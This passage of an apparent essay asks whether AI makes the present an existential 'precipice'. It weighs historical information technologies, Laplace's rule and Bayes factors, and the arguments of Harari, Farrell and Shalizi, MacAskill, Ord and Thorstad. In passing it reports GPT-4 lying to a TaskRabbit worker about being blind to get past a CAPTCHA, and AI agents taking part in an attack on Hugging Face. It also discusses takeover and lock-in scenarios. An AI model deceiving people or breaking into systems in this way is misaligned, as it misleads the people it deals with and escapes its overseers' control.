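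The delays of a century or more in the table are for writing and print. Both needed literate people, and printed material was also expensive to transport. The telegraph and radio had effects within months because merchants already wanted price information and listeners only had to switch on a set. But the delays are not all measured from the same kind of event. The five weeks in Germany are counted from a change in who controlled the radio, which was a much older device.

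The people who made these claims were often right about how large the change would be but wrong about its effects. Barlow may also turn out to be right about the scale. Marconi and Briggs and Maverick knew that information would travel faster, but they assumed that the people sending it would want peace. Writers repeat such quotations because the predictions turned out so badly, so they are not a random sample. Plenty of merchants in 1866 must have predicted correctly that the cable would be good for business, but nobody quotes them. The table therefore shows that well-informed people can be badly wrong about a technology, but not how often they were.

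This evidence better supports the claim that the effects depended on institutions, because several of the studies observed the same technology under different institutions. German radio reduced support for the Nazis under the Weimar government but increased it after they took power. Mobile internet lowered approval of governments only where they did not censor it.

None of the effects was permanent in the way a precipice requires. Religion came closest, since much of Germany still follows the Protestant or Catholic faith its rulers chose in the sixteenth century. But Zhao mentions that Augsburg had seven Lutherans for every three Catholics in 1645, equal numbers by the 1750s and a Catholic majority soon afterwards. Austria had a great many Protestants until its emperors suppressed them, so the first outcome was reversed there too, though by coercion.

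Makrehchi goes further and writes that "history offers no examples of true singularities", only rapid changes that people eventually learned to govern. His list runs from writing to the internet and includes the Black Death and nuclear weapons. Of these, he treats only nuclear weapons as a danger to civilisation as a whole, and they are not an information technology. He gives an overview without measuring the effects, and people suffered greatly before some of these changes were brought under control. Europe took about three centuries to stop trying witches, and Rwanda's government was replaced only after many people had been killed. However, none of the information technologies in the table led to human extinction or to a world order that nobody could change.

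### What the comparisons can't detect

Steinwender compared the same two cities before and after the cable. The studies that measured the effects of print, radio and mobile internet instead compare places that had more of a technology with places that had less, so they miss any effect that reached everyone equally. Suppose German radio lowered support for democracy by ten points across the whole country, because even people without a set heard about Hitler's speeches the next day, and by two more points where reception was good. A comparison of towns with strong and weak signals would show only the two-point difference. Similarly, if printed books made all of Europe richer, including cities without a press, Dittmar's comparison would not show it.

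The measured effects may therefore be much smaller than the total effects. They may also overstate the total. If one city's presses attracted merchants who would otherwise have settled in a nearby city, Dittmar's 21 percent would partly reflect people shifting between cities. He finds evidence against this, but his estimate of print's share of all urban growth depends on that evidence being right.

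Extinction or a permanent world order would affect everyone, so comparing towns is the wrong way to tell how close an earlier technology came to causing either. We have only the historical outcome to go on, which is a single case for each technology.

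## Decide whether that record counts against the claim

One outcome for each technology is weak evidence, but sceptics can combine the outcomes. They object that people called writing, print, the telegraph, radio and the internet epoch-making, yet none of them made its own time a precipice. They conclude that AI, another information technology that people call epoch-making, probably doesn't make the present a precipice either.

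A weaker complaint is that people always exaggerate the importance of new inventions. At most, this is a reason to ignore their predictions. If a farmer predicts a flood every spring and is usually wrong, his neighbours learn almost nothing from him about how likely a flood is. They should check how often the river has flooded instead. The stronger objection relies on the same kind of record for information technologies, and it would be just as strong if Marconi and Barlow had never made a prediction. The old claims only help to identify which technologies were important enough to count.

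### Six cases and no precipice

In 1774 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen in the next case as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible underlying rate, from never to always, as equally likely, then gives more weight to rates that fit the record better. The result is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one where the thing happened and one where it didn't. With television, the five technologies become six, and none of them brought a precipice. For AI, the seventh, the rule gives

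(0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 12.5 percent.

A one-in-eight chance is consistent with the objection's "probably", but it is hardly negligible. It is the chance that AI makes the present a dangerous period, which people might still survive. If the risk of existential catastrophe during such a period were one in six, Ord's guess for this century, the chance that AI creates such a period and a catastrophe follows would be about 2 percent.

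Much of the 12.5 percent comes from the imaginary cases. With no record, the rule gives 50 percent, which few people would accept for a technology they knew nothing about. But six cases are too few to justify a very low figure. Even if one information technology in ten brought a precipice, there would be a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) that none of the first six did.

The choice of reference class, the set of cases we compare AI with, matters even more. Someone could list a hundred major technologies, from the plough to antibiotics, and find that only nuclear weapons had brought a precipice. Someone else could count only technologies able to kill on a global scale, of which nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the clearest examples.

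| Reference class | Cases | Precipices | Probability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technologies | 6 | 0 | 12.5 percent |
| Major technologies of every kind | 100 | 1 | 2 percent |
| Able to kill on a world scale, if only nuclear weapons brought a precipice | 2 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Able to kill on a world scale, if engineered pathogens did too | 2 | 2 | 75 percent |

We can't use arithmetic to choose a row. AI is certainly an information technology, but the two sides disagree about whether it can kill on a world scale, so neither can settle the matter by choosing a class. It also isn't always obvious how to count a case. One of the first jobs of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Counting computers as a seventh information technology, one that did bring a precipice, would raise the estimate to 2/9, or 22 percent, although the atomic bomb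 came first and did not need them.

The rule also ignores everything people know about the cases except the count. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, and remarked that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Such knowledge can also be a reason for less confidence that a pattern will continue. A chemist in 1944 could have listed gunpowder, guncotton, nitroglycerine, dynamite, picric acid and TNT, none of which had put humanity's future at risk. The rule would have given the same 12.5 percent chance that a new explosive would do so, a year before the atomic bomb. A physicist would have known that this was too low, because splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases nearly as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

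I chose that example with hindsight, and most new explosives were only a little better than those before them. But the physicist could name a specific difference and explain how the danger followed from it. Anyone who says that AI doesn't belong with print and radio should be able to do the same for AI.

### Extinction leaves nobody to count it

The record also has a selection problem, because a technology that ended humanity would have left no historians. Suppose a thousand planets each adopt six information technologies, and each technology has a 10 percent chance of wiping out the inhabitants. The inhabitants of about 531 planets survive all six, and their historians all report that no technology has ever caused an extinction. On a thousand planets where the technologies are harmless, all the historians report the same. Survivors therefore can't determine from a clean record which kind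 of planet they live on, though philosophers disagree about whether survival itself is some evidence of safety.

This helps defenders of the precipice claim less than it might seem to, because survivors can still count near misses. The history of nuclear weapons includes several, such as the one aboard the submarine B-59, but there is no known case in which the telegraph or television came close to killing everyone.

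People would also survive a lock-in and be able to observe it. If print had let one church fix its doctrines for ever, people would still be living under that church. Harari thinks the Catholic Church may be the most successful institution in history, judged by its longevity, spread and power, even though its mechanisms for correcting its own errors were weak. Yet it lost most of northern Europe within about a century of Gutenberg's press. People still remember other ways of living, replace their governments and change their religions, so they are not under a lock-in so perfect that nobody notices it because all memory of the alternatives is gone.

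The absence of past lock-ins is therefore evidence against the claim. It is especially relevant to AI's capacity to process information because surveillance and control over public opinion would lead to lock-in more directly than to extinction.

### Harari's reply

Harari would reject the first row of the table, because he thinks AI differs in kind from the other six technologies. In *Nexus* he calls it the "first technology in history that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself". Earlier inventions gave people more power but left them to decide how to use it. A bomb, for example, doesn't choose its victims. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about the book, Harari says that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary or a new holy book, whereas AI can write both.

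He sees two main dangers. AI could make conflicts between rival powers more destructive, or people everywhere could end up controlled by algorithms that they can neither understand nor stop. If a totalitarian regime conquers the world, he writes, a machine might run it instead of a human dictator. He adds that nuclear technology posed one great threat that everyone could picture, whereas AI creates hundreds that are hard to imagine, including new kinds of financial crisis.

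Harari needs a stronger sense of "decision", in which a system chooses steps that nobody specified. *Nexus* points out that computers already help determine who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. But American lenders used credit scores long before language models existed, and a formula that adds points for paid bills can refuse a loan without any person looking at the application. If that counts as making a decision, AI is not the first technology to do so, and credit scores brought no precipice. Unpredictability isn't enough to make an output a decision either. *AI futures* (2026), in a summary of Harari's argument, notes that nobody knows in advance what a chatbot will say, and that one may invent court cases when a lawyer asks for a brief, but the roll of a die is also unpredictable.

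In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2026 review, Robinson retells an example that comes closer. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-4 model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have a visual impairment, a lie that nobody had programmed.

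Robinson objects that AI only simulates thought, and notes that Harari himself is uneasy about the word "goal" because GPT-4 has no desires. This matters for deciding whether a model deserves blame, but much less for deciding whether it is dangerous, since the simulated lie still persuaded a real person. The review also gives a better reason to doubt that AI will simply strengthen dictators: rulers control their officials partly through fear, and they can't imprison an AI.

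### A third transformation

Qi's history of information processing gives a different reason for treating AI as a new kind of thing. It places writing, print and the internet within the second transformation, language, so AI has only two predecessors, life and language, instead of six. Neither seems to have put its own time on a precipice, so Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 percent. This is double the estimate from six predecessors because a shorter record is weaker evidence against a precipice, not because anyone has found new evidence of danger.

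The comparison with language looks worse from the point of view of other species. Many large animals died out after humans reached Australia and the Americas, though climate change may have been partly responsible. If AI becomes to people what people were to those animals, the second transformation is a warning. But the animals died because of what people did, such as hunting them and burning their habitats, and language only helped people do these things.

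Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, also argue that AI goes beyond writing and print, because writing stores ideas and print copies them, while AI generates new ones. They express this as an equation for the output of mental work:

*P* = *A* × *C*^α × *K*^β × *E*^γ

where *C* is people's capacity to think, *K* is the knowledge they can use, *E* is their effort and *A* covers everything else. The exponents add up to 1. Writing and print increased *K*, while AI multiplies both *C* and *E*. Fang and colleagues speak of a revolution when the gain in productivity passes a certain threshold, but they don't say what the threshold is.

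The equation alone can't show whether AI is a greater revolution than print, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each exponent is one third and AI doubles both capacity and effort, output rises by 59 percent, since 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59. If print gave people eight times as much knowledge, output doubled, since 8^(1/3) = 2, which would make print the greater revolution. The equation treats a difference in kind as a difference in size, and only measurement could settle which change was larger. It also has no term for danger.

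### Markets, bureaucracies and print

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make the best case for keeping AI in the same class as earlier technologies. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, not intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

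Hayek's tin price, a census and a language model all reduce a complicated world to a summary people can use. The language model does this by condensing an enormous body of text. Each summary loses information, sometimes with serious consequences. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the growing trouble in housing.

When a job applicant asks a chatbot for a covering letter, Farrell and colleagues see the applicant as dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier letter writers and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot seems like a person partly because people find it easier to think of large systems as characters, as they also do with markets and states. Shalizi (2025), one of the four researchers, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

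This classification helps the objection a little. Adding markets, bureaucracies and democracies to the six information technologies makes nine cases without a precipice, and Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/11, or 9 percent. But Farrell and colleagues think the potential impact of models looks greater when they are seen as cultural technologies, given how much print and markets changed the world. They also stress that libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, which limited the harm from earlier technologies, took long and deliberate effort to establish.

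Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *AI as social technology*. One of their examples shows how much harm a system can do without intentions. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. None of the six information technologies caused a catastrophe that large by itself, though this one was not permanent.

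Farrell and Shalizi also doubt Harari's earlier claim that AI strengthens dictatorships and weakens democracy. Officials who once falsified harvest figures could learn to manipulate the documents fed into a model. And a government that punishes open dissent destroys some of the evidence it would need to train a model to predict unrest. *Understanding AI as a social technology* observes that much of the wider debate has set the scenario *AI 2027* against *AI as Normal Technology*. None of the arguments above depends on either forecast.

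Farrell and colleagues are weakest on agents. They accept that future AI systems could have the abilities of intelligent agents, but treat this as a separate question. The 2026 essay still calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This shows that a statistical model of text can take part in a break-in once someone connects it to the right tools, so knowing what a system is made of doesn't tell us what it will do with tools. The attack doesn't prove that the models had motives of their own, since it began in a hacking test.

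### Comparing print and AI feature by feature

Both sides have so far compared whole technologies. Qadri and colleagues call these comparisons "gestalt analogies" and object that they leave unclear which property the technologies are supposed to share. They recommend asking where in human activity a technology acts, what principle it follows there, and what mechanism puts that principle into practice. The first question matters because the same technology can affect different activities differently. The telegraph, for example, sped up news reports and also reorganised commodity trading.

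They apply the method to AI and the index. An index sends readers to a page where they can check the source. A language model blends patterns from many sources before it answers, so readers can't easily trace the answer, and adding citations afterwards only partly solves this. The method also works for print and AI, but it needs separate columns for a model that answers questions and an agent that carries out tasks.

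| | Print | Model that answers questions | Agent that carries out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Distributing texts | Finding and summarising knowledge | Doing work on computers |
| Principle | Reproduce what someone wrote | Infer a likely answer | Choose steps towards a goal |
| Mechanism | Inked type on paper | Prediction from patterns in text | A model connected to tools, which responds to the results |
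| Structural consequence | Many near-identical copies | Sources are hard to trace | Steps that no person chose |
| Contingent consequences | Which ideas spread, and who controls the presses | Whose views the answers favour | What the agent can reach, and who can stop it |

Even the entry for print's structural consequence is disputed. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein emphasised the fixity of printed texts in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printing was full of piracy and mistakes, and that people had to work hard to make printed books trustworthy. In 1631, for example, the royal printers in London left "not" out of a commandment and reproduced the error in about a thousand Bibles, which read "Thou shalt commit adultery".

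The table supports part of Harari's reply. Agents differ from print in where they act, in principle and in mechanism, so the history of print is a poor guide to what they will do. A model that answers questions is closer to print, because a person still has to read the answer and decide how to act.

But showing that AI is unlike print doesn't show that it is like nuclear weapons. The physicist in 1944 could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium. The difference Harari points to, that AI chooses its own steps, gives no comparable way to predict extinction or permanent tyranny. For either to happen, someone would have to give AI agents access to things that matter, or fail to keep them out, and people would then have to be unable to stop them. Both conditions are in the bottom row of the table, among the consequences that depend on what people and institutions do.

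Qadri and colleagues accept that the line between structural and contingent consequences is disputable, and agents are a good example. A company could require a person to approve every step, so letting an agent act without approval is a choice. But if a task takes 10,000 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone has to spend 83 hours approving them. Most companies will want to skip the approvals, because an agent is useful mainly when nobody has to watch it.

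### Acting and processing

Harari's reply is about what AI systems do and has little to do with how much information they process. A model that sorts a million replies about the reservoir processes a lot of information, but nothing happens to the reservoir until an official acts on the result. By contrast, in November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. It processed hardly any information but disrupted thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. A switch that launched every nuclear missile whenever a single sensor tripped would be an existential danger, though it would process only one bit.

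Harari writes that AI can process information by itself "and thereby replace humans in decision-making". That is partly right, since an agent that couldn't read computer code would have been no use in the attack on Hugging Face. Qi says that AI in research can only make suggestions when it lacks access to scientific tools, but that its role changes qualitatively once it can run the software and instruments itself. Processing makes an agent more competent, but how dangerous it is also depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can stop it.

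If Harari is right, the present may well be a precipice, but for different reasons than those in the original claim. According to the four premises, collective decisions have higher stakes because institutions can process more information. Harari instead needs to show that AI systems will act without people's approval, that people will be unable to stop them, and that the results will be permanent. Google's token counts are not evidence for any of these three claims.

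The record of earlier technologies is modest evidence against the original argument, because people already used print and bureaucracies to read, copy and summarise at scale without bringing about a precipice. It is weaker evidence against Harari's argument, because none of the six technologies chose its own steps.

The two arguments overlap when an institution hands a decision to AI because it has too much to read. Suppose a court lets a model set prison sentences because its judges can't get through the files. The volume of information explains why the court gave up the decision, but the harm comes from the sentences. The court can take the decision back as long as it still has judges who know how to sentence.

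## Set a prior and work out how much evidence is needed

Counting earlier information technologies gave a one-in-eight prior that AI makes the present a precipice, but counting people gives a far lower one. MacAskill asks how likely anyone is to be among the most influential people who will ever live, where influence means the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly. If humanity has a long future, almost everyone has yet to be born, so it is very unlikely, on priors, that the most influential people are alive today.

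### One person among a hundred trillion

MacAskill begins with the Self-Sampling Assumption, which Bostrom named. According to the assumption, people should set their prior, the probability they start with before looking at any evidence, as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. By the same reasoning, a Scot's prior probability of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

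The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Even with only a billion people in each century, that leaves room for 10,000 trillion more. If humanity also settled one star in a thousand in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be a trillion trillion. The chance of belonging to the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion. MacAskill makes things easier for his opponents by supposing that only a hundred trillion people are still to come, which gives

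10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 1 in 100 million.

That is about the chance of winning a lottery. But people do win lotteries, and they are right to believe it once they have checked their tickets, so a tiny prior doesn't rule a claim out. It depends on the strength of the evidence, which statisticians measure with the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The model that searched for dissidents flagged 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else, so a flag had a Bayes factor of 99. The rule for using it is

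odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before.

For the dissidents, odds of about 1 to 6,400 became odds of 1 to 65, or 1.5 percent. To raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, odds of about 1 to 100 million must become odds of 1 to 9. That takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. A medical trial that barely reaches statistical significance gives a factor of around 3 on reasonable assumptions, and statisticians have called a factor of 100 "decisive". Reaching 11 million would take fifteen such trials, all independent and all pointing the same way.

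(A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That is the odds after the evidence, which in his example would be 1 to 9. His figure of 10 million is correct on the standard definition, so the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

MacAskill doubts that the case for either the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In deserves more weight than one good trial. The arguments are informal, they mostly concern events that haven't happened, and few outside critics have examined them closely. They also don't rest on a well-understood mechanism, whereas a physicist's warning about the atomic bomb in 1944 would have.

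### Why the claim is fishy

If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, whatever order appears had a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody doubts that they are seeing that order. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, everyone will suspect that the dealer never shuffled. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when a fairly ordinary alternative would explain the evidence much better. When people seem to be living at the hinge of history, the ordinary alternative is that they have made a mistake.

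The possibility of mistakes limits how large the Bayes factor can be. If thoughtful people in ordinary times wrongly conclude that they live at the hinge one time in a thousand, and people at the real hinge always recognise it, then reaching that conclusion is only 1,000 times as probable at the hinge as elsewhere. This raises a prior of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. For a factor of ten million, at most one person in ten million in ordinary times could make this mistake. MacAskill sees no reason to think that anyone is so reliable about the distant future.

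He suspects two biases in particular. One is salience: people see the events around them more clearly than those of other centuries. His example is Li Si, whose "one moment in 10,000 ages" was Qin's chance to conquer its rivals. Li Si warned that if the king hesitated, the feudal lords would recover and unite, and then even a ruler as virtuous as the legendary Yellow Emperor couldn't take their lands. Li Si may have judged the armies of his day correctly, but he couldn't compare his moment with the next two thousand years.

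The other is confirmation bias. Li Si was arguing for a war he wanted, and MacAskill admits to a similar motive. He would like the world to do more to prevent extinction, and it would if people thought the risk was high.

### The average of 1/N is not 1 over the average

Mogensen accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption for the sake of argument but rejects the calculation, because he treats the size of the future population as uncertain. Let *N* be the number of people still to be influential, counted in millions and including those now alive, and let *F* be the claim that someone is among the million most influential of them. Then

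Pr(*F*, if *N* = *n*) = 1/*n*

and averaging over all the possible values of *N* gives

Pr(*F*) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

where E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. It is tempting to use 1/E(*N*) instead, as Mogensen thinks an earlier draft of MacAskill's chapter did. The two can be very far apart. Take Mogensen's 10 percent chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people, is the last, and suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow:

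| What happens | Probability | *N* (millions) | 1/*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present generation is the last | 10 percent | 7,700 | 1 in 7,700 |
| A trillion trillion people follow | 90 percent | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The expected value of *N* is about 0.9 × 10¹⁸, so 1/E(*N*) is roughly one in a million trillion, as in MacAskill's larger case. But E(1/*N*) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600.

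The algebra is correct, but a sceptic can reasonably object that the 10 percent is already an estimate of danger, which is a large part of what the hinge claim asserts. Almost all of the 1 in 77,000 also comes from the first row, where it is easier to be among the most influential because there is so little competition. But assuming that a hundred trillion people will follow also means taking a very optimistic view of the danger.

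Changing the unit from individuals to generations affects the prior even more. If there is a 10 percent chance that this generation is the last, the prior that it is the most influential from now on is at least 10 percent, because a last generation has no later ones to compare with. This version is closer to what Parfit and Ord meant, since they wrote about periods rather than a million individuals.

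MacAskill could instead base the prior only on people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that this matters little to somebody deciding whether to act now or wait, since nobody can send money to the past. It would also be an awkward argument for MacAskill, who believes that people today are more influential than their ancestors.

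### Ord's alternative prior

Ord responded to the first version of the argument by proposing a Jeffreys prior. This works like Laplace's rule but adds half an imaginary case on each side instead of a whole one, so that after *n* centuries without a hinge, the next century gets a probability of

(0 + ½) / (*n* + 1) = 1 / (2*n* + 2).

The prior is about 1 in 200 if we count the hundred centuries since farming began, 1 in 4,000 if we count 2,000 centuries of human existence, and 1 in 14 if we count the six centuries since Gutenberg. MacAskill objects to this sensitivity to where the count starts. He adds that the rule would have placed the most influential people in the past. Someone who applied it at the dawn of farming would have been 94 percent confident that the hinge would come within the next hundred centuries.

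MacAskill also objects that Ord's proposal treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". That difference seems justified. A very funny person doesn't prevent a funnier one from being born later, but extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once and leaves nothing for later people to decide. MacAskill accepts that there are reasons to expect more influence early in history, but he counts them as evidence rather than as part of the prior. Either method is fine, as long as nobody counts the same reason in both places.

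### Are later people more influential?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't need a prior, is that influence has grown over time, mainly because people have learned more and found better opportunities. Knowledge should keep growing, so people born later will probably be more influential than anyone alive now.

Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also thought slavery was natural and celebrated torture, so even their best efforts to improve the long-run future might have done harm. People in 1970 understood more, but still far less than we do now. Scientists only developed the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never begin, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

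Mogensen points out that nearly all of this evidence compares the present with some earlier date. MacAskill gives little evidence that people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200, so the trend of rising influence is largely just the claim that the present is special. By MacAskill's own reasoning, such a claim starts with a low prior.

The claim that influence grows with time is also odd, because causes come before effects. Someone who helped to found modern science in 1600 affected everything that scientists have done since. MacAskill can reply that such effects are a kind of investment, which his definition leaves out. But Mogensen can't find a clear line between investment and direct spending. Time spent recruiting altruists counts as investment, while shaping the values of a religion apparently does not. If investment meant any spending aimed at a distant benefit, all work on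 the long-run future would be investment, and nobody who cared about that future would have to choose between investing and spending directly.

These objections considerably weaken the argument as advice for donors. People in 2126 will still very likely know more than people do now, but that knowledge will come too late to help with a permanent decision that somebody else is about to make.

### One planet, growing fast

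MacAskill grants that two unusual features of the present support the hinge claim. One is that everybody lives on a single planet, so one disaster could kill everyone, each person controls an unusually large share of civilisation's resources, and a message can reach almost anybody at once. If people settle other stars, messages between them will take years.

He thinks the fact that people live on only one planet should move us far from the prior, but he warns against overstating it. The yearly chance of a large asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million, and a hostile superintelligence could follow people to a second planet. People may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case living on one planet doesn't single out this century.

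He finds the other feature, fast economic growth, more persuasive. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. If it grew at only 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ economies of today's size for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must eventually slow. Fast growth also means that people run through possible inventions quickly and are more likely to find one that decides the future. If there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

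That comes to 1 in 1,000 per century if it is spread evenly over a hundred centuries. This is 100,000 times higher than 1 in 100 million, although the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is about a century and the second is about individuals. MacAskill argues that growth doesn't favour this century over the next few. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, which could reduce people's influence even during important events.

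### How MacAskill's view has moved

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many people who care about the long-run future would give a probability above 30 percent to living in the most influential century. His own estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said the range felt very made-up.

By 2025 he had changed his view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he described his earlier argument as an "outside view", based on the expectation that long-run trends will continue and that the present is ordinary. An "inside view" is based on how a particular process works. He had informally compared the two over the years and thought the inside view had better predicted the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, and progress in solar power and AI. He now took seriously the possibility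 of human-level AI within three to five years.

He also gave a reason the next five to ten years might be special. Companies are raising their spending on AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which they can do only once. This partly answers his own objection that fast growth doesn't distinguish this century from the next.

The track record gives some evidence of how often such reasoning goes wrong, and that error rate limited the Bayes factor. But it isn't strong evidence. MacAskill said he wished he had done the comparison more formally, and a list of four successes recalled afterwards may leave out failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share many of his new views.

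In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates how much this century may decide. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. If the variance fell evenly over a million centuries, each would account for a millionth of the total fall.

MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover. A dominant government could have an AI system enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Leaders could live indefinitely as digital copies. A ruler could design citizens to support the regime, so nobody would have to watch them. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, and all of it depends on AI far more capable than today's.

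MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in, and that people could improve the outcome without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Their claim concerns influence more than danger.

### The danger has to end

The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different assumption, namely that the present danger is temporary. Suppose that every century is worth *v* and has the same risk *r* of ending everything. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or 4*v* if the risk is 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds

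*f* × *v*

whatever the value of *r*. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of one century, because the people it saves will probably die out soon anyway. The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls to almost nothing.

| What happens to a risk of 20 percent per century | Gain from cutting this century's risk to 18 percent |
|---|---|
| It never falls | 0.1 centuries |
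| It falls to 0.01 percent after 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
| It falls to 0.01 percent after this century | 200 centuries |

People who warn urgently of a precipice usually assume something like the last row. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk, including growing wisdom and settlements on other planets, too weak. The present could still be dangerous, but anyone who argues for a precipice from a high estimate of today's risk also has to explain why later centuries will be so much safer. Lock-in is one possible explanation, since a regime that could prevent all disruption could probably prevent most catastrophes too, but the regime itself might be bad.

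### How much of the risk comes from information processing?

Ord's 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years includes 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Without it, the remaining risk is

1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15.

This is a rough figure. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord asked readers to take his numbers only as "the right order of magnitude".

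Neither the 1 in 10 nor the 1 in 15 measures the risk from information processing. The 1 in 10 is for machines that act against people, while the four premises concern decisions that institutions make for people. Much of the 1 in 15 comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Ord groups the outcome closest to permanent surveillance, which he calls a dystopia, with other human-made risks and gives the group a combined probability of 1 in 50.

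Suppose that a tenth of the risk from unaligned AI arises because institutions with too much to read hand their decisions to machines, and that half of the 1 in 50 comes from governments that use AI to control their citizens. Each contributes 1 percent, so information processing would account for a risk of about 2 percent, or an eighth of Ord's total of 1 in 6. Those shares are guesses, and someone else might double them. But a writer who cites the whole 1 in 6 as evidence about information processing is assuming that information processing accounts for all of the risk.

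In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord revised his view of the individual risks but gave no new figures for them. He considered the risk from climate change lower than before, partly because emissions are no longer on the worst path and partly because scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming. He considered the risk from nuclear weapons higher because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The evidence on pandemics was mixed, since researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year but health institutions performed worse than he had expected.

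Ord observes that his book focused on agents trained to win games, whereas language models are not inherently agents and have read a vast amount about human values. The book's scenario therefore does not directly apply to them. He still expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of language models, and he worried about the race between companies. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the fact that language models are not inherently agents is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Little of the change in Ord's thinking concerned how much information AI can process.

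### Three priors and three Bayes factors

The table applies Bayes factors of 3, 100 and 10 million to both senses of the claim. For the strong sense, the priors are MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, the 1 in 200 that a Jeffreys prior gives when the count starts with farming, and the 1 in 8 from six information technologies. MacAskill's prior is for a narrower claim about individuals, so it is best read as an extreme sceptic's position.

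The weak sense, that the present is a turning point, needs much higher priors because turning points are common. If one comes every 250 years and lasts 25, a randomly chosen year has a 10 percent chance of falling in one, or 25 percent if one comes every century. If three of the six earlier information technologies brought a turning point, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance that the seventh will too.

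| Sense | Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 1 million | 9 percent |
| Strong | 1 in 200 | 1.5 percent | 33 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| Strong | 1 in 8 | 30 percent | 93 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| Weak | 10 percent | 25 percent | 92 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| Weak | 25 percent | 50 percent | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
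| Weak | 50 percent | 75 percent | 99 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

With a Bayes factor of 100, the probability of the strong claim ranges from one in a million to 93 percent, depending on the prior. People may therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the present is a precipice. The weak claim depends much less on the prior, since evidence that statisticians would call decisive makes it very probable under any of the three priors.

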